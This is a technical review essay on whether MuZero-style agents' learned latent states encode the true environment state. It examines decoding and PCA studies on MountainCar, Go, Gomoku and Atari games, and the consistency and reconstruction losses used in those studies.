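An episode starts with the car at rest near the valley floor and ends when it reaches $x = 0.5$, or after 200 steps. Every step costs a reward of −1, so the rewards are identical until the car reaches the goal. If the agent needs $n$ more steps to get there, the value of its state is

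$$v = -\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\gamma^i = -\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}$$

With the discount of 0.997 that de Vries and colleagues used, a state's value is close to minus the number of steps left. Two similar states can have very different step counts. By the equations above, a car at $x = 0$ with a velocity of 0.030 that keeps pushing right reaches the goal in 34 steps, for a value of about −32. With a velocity of 0.025, it stops near $x = 0.22$, rolls back and needs another run-up.

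The agents had latents of four or eight numbers. Each of their networks had two layers with 32 hidden units, and the encoder received only the current position and velocity. The search ran 11 simulations per move, and training unrolled the dynamics network for three steps.

This is about the easiest setting for recovering the true state from a latent. Even the smaller latent has twice as many numbers as the observation, which is the complete state. Both variables also affect the value, so training is unlikely to discard either. The experiment can't test whether MuZero keeps details that don't affect reward, such as the colour of the corridor's wall.

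De Vries and colleagues justify the small scale by arguing that a latent space can be drawn in at most three dimensions and that MuZero takes a lot of compute to train. Even these agents each took about half a day to train on ordinary processors. They were also unstable, with large differences between runs of the same algorithm.

### Principal component analysis

Four numbers are one too many for a plot, so the paper reduces them to three with principal component analysis (PCA). The method looks for the directions in which a cloud of points spreads out most. It subtracts the mean latent $\bar z$ from each of the $N$ latents, computes their covariance matrix $C$, and finds its eigenvectors $w_j$:

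$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i - \bar z)(z_i - \bar z)^\top, \qquad C w_j = \lambda_j w_j$$

The eigenvector with the largest $\lambda$ is the direction of greatest variance, and each later one is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. The three plotted coordinates of a latent are $w_j^\top(z - \bar z)$ for the three largest eigenvalues. The share of the variance they keep is the sum of those three eigenvalues divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. In a blog post about the project, de Vries and Voskuil put this share at about 90%.

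PCA receives no positions or velocities, so unlike a probe it can't learn to predict them from examples. It is also linear, and the paper uses it instead of nonlinear projections because those could distort the relations between states. But PCA doesn't produce a score for how well the latents determine the car's state, so the reader has to judge that from the plot.

### A bent copy of the state grid

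At the start of training, the latents of all states lie almost on top of one another. As the agent learns, they spread out until they fill the available space. To compare the final arrangement with the car's true state, de Vries and colleagues drew vertical bars across the grid of positions and velocities and passed every grid point through the encoder. The bars reappear in order on a curved sheet, compressed in some places and stretched in others. The paper concludes that MuZero recovers the state space "to a large extent", although no loss term requires it.

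The spreading in the plots shows that training rearranged the states, but training may not have added any information about them. An untrained network can already preserve an input as small as position and velocity, and the paper does not probe the untrained encoder to check whether it does.

Much of the rearrangement appears to depend on value. States with low values gather on one side of the projection and states with high values on the other. On the original grid, a successful drive follows a sharp edge between low and high values. A small loss of speed there sends the car back for another run-up, as in the example with velocities of 0.030 and 0.025. The encoder places states on opposite sides of this edge far apart. De Vries and colleagues describe the result as a space in which states are close together if the car can get from one to the other quickly.

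The plots can't show whether the encoder groups states by the travel time between them or, more simply, by value. The paper notes that the two coincide in MountainCar because it has a single starting region and a single goal. A valley with a goal at each end would distinguish them, since two cars about to reach opposite goals would have the same value but be far apart in travel time. Grouping by value seems the safer interpretation, because MuZero's loss includes value but not travel time.

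### An artefact of the rescaling

De Vries and colleagues also plotted how often each of the four latent numbers takes each value between 0 and 1. All four distributions bulge at the two ends, as if the agent were using its latent as a set of switches. The cause is a step in the architecture. Both the encoder and the dynamics network rescale their output by its own smallest and largest element:

$$z_{\text{scaled}} = \frac{z - \min(z)}{\max(z) - \min(z)}$$

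For example, (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8) becomes (0, 0.33, 0.67, 1). Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced this step to keep the numbers in the same bounded range as the action input. As a side effect, every latent contains at least one 0 and one 1. Each latent has four numbers, so at least a quarter of all plotted values are 0 and at least a quarter are 1, whatever the agent has learned.

The rescaling formula sets the smallest of the four numbers to 0 and the largest to 1, so only two can vary. This rules out most points with coordinates between 0 and 1, although the paper says MuZero could in theory still produce any of them. The possible latents form twelve flat squares, one for each choice of smallest and largest number, and the squares meet at right angles. A sheet of car states must bend where it crosses from one square to the next, so some of the bending in the plots may come from the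 rescaling rather than the task. Fixing two numbers would hardly matter in a latent of thousands.

### Two paths for one drive

De Vries and colleagues then took a successful drive and plotted two paths through the latent space. One connects the encoded latents of the observations along the way. The other connects the latents unrolled from the first observation using the actions the agent took. Both paths start at the same point and describe the same drive, but the unrolled path diverges into a completely different region of the latent space. They report seeing this repeatedly across experiments and repetitions, but give no measured distances.

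The gap between the paths is at least as large in the full latent space as in the plot, because PCA can shorten the distance between two points but can't lengthen it. A difference in overall scale doesn't explain the gap, since both networks rescale their outputs to run from 0 to 1. The length of the drive may contribute. Even at top speed, the car would need 13 steps to cover the distance from its nearest starting point to the goal, but training unrolled the model for only three, so the loss didn't cover most of the unrolled path.

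Even within those three steps, a gap can remain because the loss never compares two latents. The prediction network can learn the right value for a car state in one region of latent space and again in another. The latent has plenty of room for such duplicates, since an eight-number latent has six free numbers after rescaling, while a value and a policy over three actions amount to only three.

De Vries and Voskuil say that the predicted values along the two paths are similar. They worry about wasted learning, because what the agent learns about a state in one region may not carry over to the other.

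The consequences are more serious for a decoder trained only on encoded latents. It might place the car on the wrong slope even if the unrolled latent still holds the correct position in another form, as in the corridor, where the dynamics network represented cell 2 as 20.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up that shares two authors with the MountainCar paper, cites the divergence as evidence that MuZero's model can depart from real transitions. The plot alone does not show this, because two different latents can give the same predictions. The follow-up also tests the predictions directly, by unrolling trained models with a given sequence of actions and comparing the total predicted reward with the total reward from the real environment. In CartPole, Lunar Lander and Breakout, the error grew as the policy that chose the actions became less like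 the one that had collected the training data. This is better evidence of a faulty model than a gap between latents, because MuZero's planner uses the predicted rewards.

### Two losses to close the gap

De Vries and colleagues tried two additions to MuZero's loss, each multiplied by a weight $\omega$. The first, which they call contrastive regularisation, penalises the distance between the two paths:

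$$L_c = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left\|\mathrm{sg}\big(h(o_{t+k})\big) - \hat z_{t+k}\right\|^2$$

Here $\hat z_{t+k}$ is the unrolled latent. Despite its name, the term is a consistency loss much like TD-MPC's, and it doesn't push different states apart as contrastive losses usually do. The stop-gradient on the encoded target makes the dynamics network's predictions move towards the encoder's output. Without the stop-gradient, the encoder could reduce the loss by giving every state the same latent.

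The second addition, decoding regularisation, uses a jointly trained decoder $D$ that reconstructs the observation from the unrolled latent:

$$L_d = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left\|o_{t+k} - D(\hat z_{t+k})\right\|^2$$

In MountainCar, this term may help much more with position than with velocity. If both enter the loss in their raw units, an error of a tenth of the variable's range adds 0.0324 to the loss for position and 0.0002 for velocity.

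The contrastive loss and the decoding loss both brought the paths closer together in MountainCar. The contrastive loss made them nearly coincide, which is expected because it measures the distance between them. The decoding loss's success was less predictable because it does not use the encoded latents of later observations.

The paper compared the variants on MountainCar and CartPole to find out whether closer paths make a better agent. It also included AlphaZero, which needs no learned model. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and receives a reward of +1 for every step, up to 500, until the pole tips too far or the cart leaves the track (Farama Foundation, *Cart Pole*).

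| | CartPole | MountainCar |
|---|---|---|
| Unrolled steps in training | 1, 5 or 10 | 3 |
| Weight $\omega$ | 0.01, 0.1 or 1 | 1 |
| AlphaZero | always solved it | learned fastest |
| Standard MuZero | solved it in about 75% of runs | learned slowest |
| Effect of the added losses | no consistent benefit | faster learning, especially with the contrastive loss |

A CartPole run counted as solved only if the agent scored 500 in all ten test episodes. CartPole performance dipped at the middle weight of 0.1, which the paper calls surprising but does not explain. In MountainCar, all the agents eventually reached the same score, so the added losses sped up learning but did not improve the final result. The MountainCar learning curves are averages over ten repetitions.

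De Vries and colleagues suspect that the extra losses help when informative rewards are rare. In CartPole, bad actions soon end the rewards. In MountainCar, every episode scores equally badly until the car first reaches the goal, but the added losses still let the model learn from the car's movements. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rewards, because the two tasks also differ in their physics. A direct test would change only the rewards within one task. Other studies that add a reconstruction loss to MuZero or TD-MPC have tested its effect on larger problems.

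### Driving blind

The last experiment measured how long an agent can rely on its model alone. De Vries and colleagues "blindfolded" MountainCar agents by giving them the true state only once every n steps. In between, the agents had to choose actions from unrolled latents.

All the MuZero variants still solved the task when they received the state only once every 10 steps, an interval more than three times as long as the sequences they had trained on. This included the standard agent, whose unrolled latents drift away from the encoded ones. Latents that don't match the encoder's can therefore still support good decisions, at least over 10 steps.

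With longer gaps, performance fell for every agent except the contrastive one with a four-number latent, which kept solving the task with up to 200 steps between observations. At 200 steps, the maximum length of an episode, it observed the car only once, at the start, and relied on its model for the rest. This is the paper's most striking result but also one of its least secure, because it comes from a single run of an algorithm whose results vary a lot between runs. The contrastive agent with an eight-number latent did not achieve it.

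Blind driving is also easier in MountainCar because the task has no randomness after the start, and the car always begins at rest within a narrow stretch of the valley. A well-timed series of pushes might work from many of those starting points, even if the agent's latent no longer encoded the car's exact position. Training a decoder on the unrolled latents and comparing its output with the car's real position at each step could have shown whether the latent stayed accurate.

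## Go and Gomoku: reading board positions from MuZero's latents

A decoder has much more to reconstruct in Go and Gomoku than in MountainCar, where two numbers describe the whole state. Guei and colleagues trained MuZero agents with decoders on both board games, unrolled the latents for up to a whole game, and compared the decoded boards with the real ones. They first released the paper in November 2024 and revised it in July 2025, and *IEEE Transactions on Artificial Intelligence* accepted it.

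In both games, Black and White take turns placing stones on the points of a grid. In Gomoku, the first player to get five in a row wins, and stones stay where they are placed. In Go, a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling the last empty point next to it, then takes them off the board. A model of Go therefore has to predict when stones are removed, while a model of Gomoku only has to add them.

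### Agents trained to be decodable

The Go agent played on a 9 by 9 board. Its observation was 1,458 numbers arranged in 18 planes, which are grids of zeros and ones with one number per point. Sixteen planes marked the current player's and the opponent's stones in each of the last eight board positions, and two showed whose turn it was. Gomoku used a 15 by 15 board and four planes, two for the current stones and two for the player to move, for a total of 900 numbers.

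The decoder applied the encoder's operations in reverse order and reconstructed every plane of the observation, so in Go it had to recover eight successive boards and the player to move from a single latent.

These agents were small by MuZero's standards, using 16 simulations per move in training where the original used 800. *Interpreting the Learned Model in MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the paper, reports using Gumbel MuZero, a variant designed to learn from small searches. Training ran for 60,000 steps over 300 rounds of self-play and unrolled the dynamics network for five moves.

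The decoder was trained jointly with the agent, with a reconstruction weight of 1, so training pushed the latents to be decodable. The board-game agents had no consistency loss, so nothing directly pulled the unrolled latents towards the encoded ones, although the same decoder had to decode both.

Joint training limits what we can conclude about ordinary MuZero from these results. Schrittwieser and colleagues wrote that their agent was free to "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics" that made its planning most accurate. Guei and colleagues' agents were more constrained because they were also trained to predict the real board for five moves ahead.

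### Decoding the current board

Guei and colleagues first decoded latents that the finished agent had encoded from positions from two stages of training. Recent positions came from the last rounds of self-play, and early positions came from the first rounds, when the agent had learned very little. The decoder placed the stones accurately for recent positions, but for early positions it drew several blurred stones that were not on the board.

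Decoding recent positions is a weak test of the latent. The input includes the current stones, and MuZero's latent for a board game keeps the shape of the board, with a separate set of numbers for each point. The encoder could copy each stone to the matching place in the latent, and the decoder could copy it back, without either having learned anything about the game.

The failures on early positions are more informative, because a network that copied stones point by point would work equally well on any board. The false stones suggest that the encoder, the decoder or both rely on patterns common in skilled play, though the experiment can't show which. Training kept only 40,000 games in storage at a time, so by the end both networks had presumably not trained on a beginner's game for a long time.

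If the decoder minimises squared error, the darkness of each blurred stone represents the probability of a stone at that point, as with the grey stones in the earlier example. *RePAIR* (2026), which describes a chess model trained to fill in missing positions from a game, shows the model's output in the same way, with more probable pieces drawn more boldly.

### Decoding after many moves

In a harder test, Guei and colleagues decoded unrolled latents. They encoded a position, applied the dynamics network once for each move the players actually made, and decoded the result after 0, 1, 5, 10 and 20 moves. They showed each decoded board next to the real board and the board decoded from the real board's encoded latent.

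In both games, the decoded boards stayed close to the real ones for the first few unrolled moves but were blurred by the 20th. In Gomoku, some faint false stones also appeared in boards decoded from latents encoded directly from real positions, so unrolling was not the only source of error. Guei and colleagues think Gomoku's larger board is the likely reason.

The eight-board history in Go makes observations easier to reconstruct for the first few moves. After one move, seven of the eight boards that the decoder must reconstruct were already in the encoder's input, and after five moves, three were. From the eighth move onwards, none were, so the agent must rely entirely on the starting position and the list of moves. This makes the results at 10 and 20 moves much better evidence about the dynamics network than those at one or five. They also go beyond the five moves covered in training.

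Guei and colleagues then unrolled whole games from the opening position and used PCA to plot each game as a path, with one point for each board. Their plots show the real and decoded observations, whereas De Vries and colleagues had applied PCA to the latents themselves in MountainCar. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded paths followed the real ones well even when the agent had seen only the opening position, though with several mistakes after long unrolling. In the Atari games, only the paths decoded after five steps stayed close. Guei and colleagues conclude that the dynamics network "effectively learns the game rules".

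This is an impressive result for an agent trained on five-move sequences. The opening board is empty, so every stone in the later boards must come from the moves fed into the dynamics network. But PCA is a coarse check, because two paths can be close even when individual stones are wrong. The path would also look roughly right if the model placed every stone correctly but never removed captured ones.

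### Measuring the errors

For a more exact comparison, Guei and colleagues averaged several errors over 500 recent games and 500 early ones. Let $\hat z_t^{(k)}$ be the latent for move $t$ after unrolling from $k$ moves earlier, and let $p_t^{(k)}$ and $v_t^{(k)}$ be the policy and value predicted from it. Without the superscript, $p_t$ and $v_t$ are the predictions from the encoded latent $h(o_t)$. The measures are:

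$$\ell_o = \frac{1}{n}\left\|D(\hat z_t^{(k)}) - o_t\right\|^2, \qquad \ell_z = \cos\left(\hat z_t^{(k)},\, h(o_t)\right)$$

$$\ell_p = -\sum_a p_t(a)\log p_t^{(k)}(a), \qquad \ell_v = \left(v_t^{(k)} - v_t\right)^2$$

The observation error $\ell_o$ is the mean squared error over the $n$ numbers in the observation. Only this one of the four measures compares the model with the real game. The other three compare the agent's unrolled latent, or the predictions from it, with what the same agent computes when it sees the board, so they can be small even if the agent misjudges the position both times. A fifth measure, for rewards, applies only to the Atari games.

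Guei and colleagues plotted these errors for latents unrolled from five moves earlier and for latents unrolled from the start of the game ($k = t$). In the second case, a later move means both a longer unrolling and a later stage of the game. Comparing the two curves at the same move helps separate these effects, because both curves then cover the same positions.

The observation errors are small, but they depend on how full the boards are. The first two rows below give approximate maxima from the plots. The last row gives the error, assuming no captures, of a decoder that correctly indicates whose turn it is but draws no stones.

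| Observation error | 9 by 9 Go | 15 by 15 Gomoku |
|---|---|---|
| Recent games, at most | about 0.008 | about 0.002 |
| Early games, at most | about 0.1 | about 0.03 |
| Drawing an empty board | 0.20 after 40 moves | 0.022 after 20 moves |

Gomoku has a lower absolute error than Go, mainly because most of its numbers are zeros. Relative to an empty-board baseline, its error is about 9%, compared with 4% for Go. The Go boards also look cleaner in the pictures.

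If the average covers all 18 planes, an error of 0.008 in Go adds up to about 12 wrong numbers out of 1,458, or 1.5 on each of the eight boards. A misplaced stone produces two wrong numbers, one where the stone should be and one where it shouldn't. So even the largest average error on recent games is less than one misplaced stone per board, compared with about nine per board on early games.

### Different latents for the same board

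The plots of latent similarity most likely show cosine similarity with its sign reversed, as is usual when it is used as a loss. The plotted values run from about −0.58 to −0.56 for recent Go games, but the cosine similarity between two MuZero latents can't be negative, because MuZero rescales every number in a latent to lie between 0 and 1. If the sign is reversed, the real similarity is about 0.57.

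That isn't high, since two unrelated arrays with numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 would have a similarity of about 0.75. Real latents are not spread evenly, so this isn't an exact baseline, but the figure is not evidence that the unrolled latents nearly coincide with the encoded ones. In Go, the decoder appears to recover almost the same board from two rather different latents. Guei and colleagues' decoder could learn to handle both kinds of latent because it trained on both. De Vries and colleagues found a similar separation in MountainCar but had no decoded observations for their standard agent.

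The value network can assign quite different values to an unrolled latent and the encoded one, even when the decoder reconstructs nearly the right stones from the unrolled latent. In recent Go games, the value error reaches about 0.1, which means a typical difference of about 0.3 on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

The latent, policy and value errors also zigzag from one move to the next in both games, with higher errors for the second player's moves. Guei and colleagues infer that the model predicts the first player's moves better, but they don't explain why it would. Part of the zigzag in the policy error could come from measuring it with cross-entropy, which is zero for two identical policies only if they are certain of one move. If the agent spreads its probability evenly over ten moves, the cross-entropy is $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ even if unrolling has changed nothing. So the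 policy error would alternate if one player usually had more reasonable moves. This can't account for the zigzag in the latent and value errors, which are unaffected by such uncertainty. Guei and colleagues do not list the observation error among those that zigzag, so the imbalance may not affect the decoded boards much.

### Placing stones and capturing them

A Go board can be decoded correctly after 20 moves only if the model has tracked captures as well as placements. Suppose White has a single stone in the corner, where it has only two neighbouring points, and Black captures it by playing on one and later the other. A model that recorded only where each player had moved would still show the white stone. To remove it, the model has to detect that the second black stone filled the last empty neighbour. For a large group, the model has to check every point around it, which may mean combining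 information from opposite sides of the board.

In Gomoku, each move only adds a stone, so the board after 20 moves is the starting board plus ten black and ten white stones. The Gomoku results therefore test how long the latent can store a growing list of stones, but not how well it handles a rule that changes stones already on the board.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measured how much of the board can be predicted from disc placement alone for Othello-GPT, a language model trained on the moves of Othello games. In Othello, every move places a disc and flips at least one of the opponent's. A linear readout that used only where discs had been placed, and ignored all flips, correctly classified 76% of squares as black, white or empty. With the labels "mine", "theirs" and "empty", it reached 80%. The paper concludes that placement explains what a linear probe recovers about black and white discs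 in Othello-GPT. The probe recovered boards that required the model to work out flips when it used the "mine" and "theirs" labels, but not when it used black and white.

Most moves in Go capture nothing, so a placement-only model would probably do better there than in Othello. Guei and colleagues do not compare their decoder with such a model, but their error figures allow a rough estimate. A captured stone that stays on the model's board for eight moves or more is wrong on all eight boards in the observation, which adds $8/1458 \approx 0.0055$ to the error. One or two such stones per position would account for the entire error of 0.008. If the average game had more captures than that, a model that never removed stones would do worse than the trained agent.

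The paper does not give the number of captures, but captures are common on a small board, so the low error makes it likely that the agent handled at least some of them. A direct test would measure the error only at points where a stone was captured during the unrolling. The placement-only model would be wrong at every such point unless a later move refilled it.

Even then, the decoder might be computing part of the capture itself. If the latent still encoded the captured stone and the stones around it, a decoder with several layers could compute that the stone should be removed. A linear probe for each point would be much less able to do this.

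### Misplaced stones in a ko

Another experiment hints at what the latents contain when training puts less weight on reconstructing the board from them. Guei and colleagues trained Go agents with reconstruction weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2, each with and without a consistency loss. All eight produced clear boards from encoded latents, and the consistency loss made hardly any difference. But with weights below 1, the decoder misplaced stones in the top-left corner of the example board, where there was a ko.

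A ko is a position in which the players could take turns capturing a single stone, repeating the same two boards forever, if the rules didn't forbid it. The two boards differ at only two points. One board has a black stone at the first point and nothing at the second, while the other has nothing at the first and a white stone at the second. If the decoder confused them on the current board, only two of the 1,458 numbers would be wrong, so the mistake would barely increase the reconstruction loss.

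The misplaced stones are surprising because this test was easy, with no unrolling and the correct stones in the encoder's input. The stones' positions also matter to the game, since a ko can decide whether a group lives or dies. The result suggests that value and policy losses do not always make the encoder keep the exact arrangement of stones in a form that a decoder can use. But it comes from a single position, and the decoder had a weaker training signal at the lower weights, so the decoder may have caused the errors.

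The clear boards at a weight of 0.1 are weak evidence that the latents would be decodable without the reconstruction loss. Even a small weight can reshape the latents over 60,000 training steps if reconstructing the board doesn't interfere with predicting values and policies, so only a run with the weight set to zero can test whether the latents encode the board without it.

Guei and colleagues had agents suitable for this test. For each game they trained a baseline without a decoder, to check that the decoder had not harmed the agent's play. They could have frozen the baseline and trained a post-hoc decoder on its latents, but they report no such experiment, and the models they offer for download are the ones with decoders. The decoded boards would be most interesting in areas where the fight is over. If a group is certain to be captured, the exact placement of its stones may have little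 effect on the result, much like the colour of the corridor's wall.

### Probes of other board-game networks

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have applied a post-hoc decoder or a probe to MuZero in chess, shogi, Go or Othello. Several researchers have examined related networks, mostly in chess, but those networks do not have to preserve information about the board from one latent state to the next.

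In the earlier *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues probed AlphaZero for human concepts in Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board. AlphaZero searches with the real rules, so it receives the correct board at every node of its tree. Its internal states can be compared with MuZero's encoded latents, but it has no equivalent of MuZero's unrolled latents.

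*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) looked for future moves inside a chess network. Probes identified the squares of both players' coming moves with high accuracy, but were less accurate for moves further ahead. Regularities in the puzzles explain some of this success, since probes on a random chess model also did notably better on the first two moves than on later ones. The paper also changed the network's activations to see which ones affected its choice of move, and the results did not always agree with the probes, particularly for the opponent's moves. A probe may therefore find an expected reply that has little influence on the network's move.

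*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) comes closest to decoding a future board. It trains a language model to answer questions about a position from the hidden states of Leela, a chess program similar to AlphaZero. Some questions give a sequence of moves and ask which pieces would then stand on certain squares. To answer, the language model has to read the current position from Leela's hidden states and then apply the moves itself. A correct answer shows that Leela's states contain the current board, but the knowledge of how the pieces move could come entirely from the language model. In Guei and colleagues' experiment, the dynamics network applies the moves before the decoder receives the latent, so a correct board after 20 moves is much better evidence about the agent's own model.

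## Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Pong: reading the screen from MuZero's latents

MuZero's latent for Go has a separate set of numbers for every point on the board, so a decoder can read each stone from a fixed place. For Atari games, MuZero shrinks the screen to a 6 by 6 grid, so each cell has to describe a block of about 16 by 16 pixels, including any small objects moving inside it. Researchers have decoded such latents in three games. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, as in table tennis. In Ms. Pac-Man, the player eats dots in a maze while ghosts give chase.

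### Decoding frozen EfficientZero agents

Ye and colleagues built EfficientZero, a version of MuZero, for a benchmark that allows only 100,000 steps of play per game, or about two hours. Besides adding the consistency loss, it predicts sums of rewards instead of single rewards and corrects value targets that come from old games. Removing the consistency loss lowered scores more than removing either of the other changes. The average over 26 games fell from 1.94 to 0.88, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player.

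To find out why, Ye and colleagues trained one decoder for an agent with the consistency loss and another for an agent without it. Each decoder used the encoder's layers in reverse order. They froze all of both agents' parameters, so the decoders' gradients never reached the agents. Such strictly post-hoc decoders are rare in work on MuZero.

The decoders reconstructed the current screen well for both agents. For latents unrolled by one to five steps, they produced recognisable pictures only for the agent with the consistency loss. The frames appear to come from Breakout, judging by the scoreboard.

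The good reconstructions of the current screen suggest that an encoder can keep much of the screen even when its loss includes only rewards, values and policies. The encoder in Ye and colleagues' setup also had to compress four frames, 110,592 numbers in total, into a latent of 2,304 numbers. But much of an Atari screen hardly changes, and the paper reports neither reconstruction errors nor a comparison with an untrained encoder.

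The bad pictures are harder to interpret. Ye and colleagues do not say whether the decoder also trained on unrolled latents. If it trained only on encoded ones, it might have failed because the dynamics network represents the same screen differently, as in the corridor, where it output 20 for cell 2. They give a similar explanation, citing "distributional shifts" between the two kinds of latent. EfficientZero also drops MuZero's rescaling, so its encoded and unrolled latents may have different ranges. If the decoder did train on unrolled latents, its failure is much stronger evidence that the dynamics network had lost information about the screen. Training a decoder only on unrolled latents would settle this. On the present evidence, one can't assume that a decoder trained on encoded latents can also decode latents unrolled without a consistency loss, at least after two hours of play.

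The success with the consistency loss was not a foregone conclusion either. EfficientZero does not compare the latents themselves. It passes both through a small network $P_1$, passes the unrolled one through a further network $P_2$, and compares the directions of the results:

$$L_c = -\cos\Big(\mathrm{sg}\big(P_1(h(o_{t+k}))\big),\; P_2\big(P_1(\hat z_{t+k})\big)\Big)$$

The loss can reach its minimum even when the two latents differ, as long as $P_1$ and $P_2$ remove the difference. The decoder receives the latents directly, without $P_1$ or $P_2$, so its pictures show that the loss made the unrolled latents easier to decode in practice.

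Without the consistency loss, EfficientZero's score fell from 20.1 to −1.5 in Pong and from 414.1 to 237.4 in Breakout. The reduced Breakout score is still far above the human reference of 30.5, but the same configuration scored only 12.0 in a shorter training run, so this is weak evidence that an agent can play well when nobody can decode its unrolled latents. Popovici (2025), in *The impact of model learning losses on the sample efficiency of MuZero*, added only the consistency loss to MuZero and found that it helped in some games but not others.

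### Agents trained to reproduce the screen

Guei and colleagues trained their Atari agents jointly with a decoder, as they had done for Go and Gomoku. The encoder received the last eight frames at 96 by 96 pixels, along with the actions. The decoder had to output only the colours of the latest frame, a total of 27,648 numbers. Because a single frame doesn't show the ball's velocity, even a perfect reconstruction would not establish that the latent contains it.

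Because Atari screens are more complex than boards, training used a reconstruction weight of 25 instead of 1 and added EfficientZero's consistency loss with a weight of 1. It again unrolled the dynamics network for five steps.

The decoder mostly got the outlines of objects right from encoded latents of recent games, but it left out Breakout's ball, blurred Pong's ball and smeared the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man. It did worse on screens from the agents' first games, where some bricks, ghosts and balls were blurred or missing.

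Unpredictable movement doesn't explain why the ghosts are blurred, because the encoder's input shows where they are. They are also much larger than a ball, so drawing them properly improves a decoder's reconstruction more. The latent might hold their positions only roughly. A ghost on the far side of the maze has little effect on the next few rewards, so an agent could do without its exact position. Guei and colleagues don't test this, but one could do so by comparing how accurately a probe locates near and distant ghosts.

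Pictures decoded from unrolled latents got worse with each further step, especially for small and moving objects. The score digits tended to blur in all three games. Breakout's paddle and bricks, Ms. Pac-Man and her ghosts, and the ball in Pong could also blur.

Guei and colleagues describe these frames as much better than EfficientZero's and suggest that their higher reconstruction weight may be the reason. The two results are not directly comparable, because Guei and colleagues trained the agent itself to be decodable, while the decoder Ye and colleagues used for EfficientZero had no influence on the agent.

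### Beyond five steps

In the PCA plots mentioned earlier, decoded Atari games stayed close to the real path for five steps and drifted away when unrolled further. Guei and colleagues point out that training covered only five steps, but their Go and Gomoku agents were trained with the same limit and stayed close for whole games.

Two differences between the games may explain this. An Atari game can last for hundreds of steps, far longer than a game on a small board. Atari actions also contain much less information. In Go, the moves specify where every new stone goes, so the dynamics network mainly has to record the stones and remove captures. In Breakout, "left" gives information only about the paddle, so the network has to compute the ball's path itself.

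Even the agreement at five steps is weak evidence about the ball. PCA captures the largest variations between screens, which in Breakout probably come from the gradual loss of bricks. Two frames can lie at almost the same point in the plot even when the ball is in different places.

The average unrolling errors in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man level off after about 100 steps. Guei and colleagues take this as a sign that the model may prevent errors from growing indefinitely. For the decoded frames, the errors could also level off because the unrolled latents no longer contain any information about the current screen. The best a decoder can do then is draw the average screen, and its error stays equal to the variance of the screens however long the unrolling continues. A plateau well below that variance would favor Guei and colleagues' explanation over this one, but they do not report the variance.

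In Pong, the reward and value errors spike at regular intervals because the model predicts points at the wrong steps. Ye and colleagues had described this difficulty three years earlier. Given one Pong frame and a list of actions, a person can easily see that a motionless paddle will miss the ball, but will find it hard to tell at which step the point will be lost. A model whose predictions run two steps late puts the ball in the wrong place even though it predicts the right outcome.

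### Turning the reconstruction weight down

Guei and colleagues also trained Breakout agents with reconstruction weights of 1, 15, 25 and 35, each with and without the consistency loss, and decoded their encoded latents into images. The images were mostly wrong at weights of 15 or less and much better at 25 or more. The consistency loss made the images much clearer. In Go, the decoded boards were clear at every setting.

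The weight on the reconstruction loss affects how fast the decoder learns, as well as how strongly MuZero's latents are pushed to contain the Breakout screen. The agents trained with stochastic gradient descent, in which the size of each update is proportional to the gradient, so a decoder with a weight of 1 takes steps 25 times smaller than one with a weight of 25, leaving aside the gradient clipping that Guei and colleagues used at high weights. After 60,000 steps, the decoder with the lower weight may not have learned to reconstruct the screen, even if the latents contain the necessary information.

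Ye and colleagues' results with frozen agents support this second explanation. A separately trained decoder reconstructed the current screen well from an agent trained without a reconstruction or consistency loss. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the two studies used different agents and amounts of data. Training a new decoder on Guei and colleagues' low-weight agents, with the agents frozen, would settle the question.

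The effect of the consistency loss on these pictures is surprising, because they are decoded from encoded latents and the loss is meant to correct unrolled ones. The loss may make the encoder keep details that help to predict the next latent, since its gradient passes back through the dynamics network into the encoder. It may also just make decoding easier, since the same decoder handles both kinds of latent and needs to learn only one format if they are similar.

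### How much a missing ball costs

The ball in Breakout covers only about two to four of the screen's 9,216 pixels, so leaving it out barely raises the squared error. A barely noticeable error of 2% in the brightness of every pixel would add about as much squared error as losing a four-pixel white ball on a black background. Raising the reconstruction weight to 25 makes the ball matter more relative to the value and policy losses, but not relative to the bricks, because it multiplies every pixel's error equally.

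Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, instead changed how much each pixel contributes to training. Their agent, SimPLe, learns to play inside a network that predicts the next frame. They replaced each pixel's loss with $\max(\text{loss}, C)$, which has no gradient once the loss falls below $C$. In the version that predicts a probability for each colour, a pixel stops affecting training when the correct colour's probability is above 97%. They found the new loss crucial, and conjecture that it lets training concentrate on small areas such as the ball in Pong.

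A decoder has even less reason to draw the ball if the latent gives only its approximate position. Say the ball covers $b$ pixels and could be in any of $m$ separate places with equal probability. As with the grey stones in Go, the best output is a ball of brightness $1/m$ in each place. Compared with drawing no ball at all, this lowers the expected error by only

$$\frac{b}{9216} \cdot \frac{1}{m}$$

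Now suppose the latent contains the ball's exact height but, for its horizontal position, only which quarter of the screen it is in. A quarter is 24 pixels wide, so a ball two pixels wide has 12 possible places. The decoder should draw a streak at 8% brightness, which looks like an empty screen. A probe for the horizontal position could predict the middle of the correct quarter. If the ball is equally often everywhere, this cuts the variance by a factor of 16, so

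$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{1}{4^2} \approx 0.94$$

The same latent would thus yield a picture with no visible ball and a probe score that most papers would call excellent.

Models trained to reproduce frames also lose small objects. *Drama* (2024) trains such a model for Atari. The smaller version's imagined Breakout frames often have no ball, while a larger version draws it in most of them. The smaller version did well in Pong, and the paper attributes the difference between the games to Breakout's coloured bricks, which use up the model's capacity. Guei and colleagues also link the quality of their latents to the game's visual complexity.

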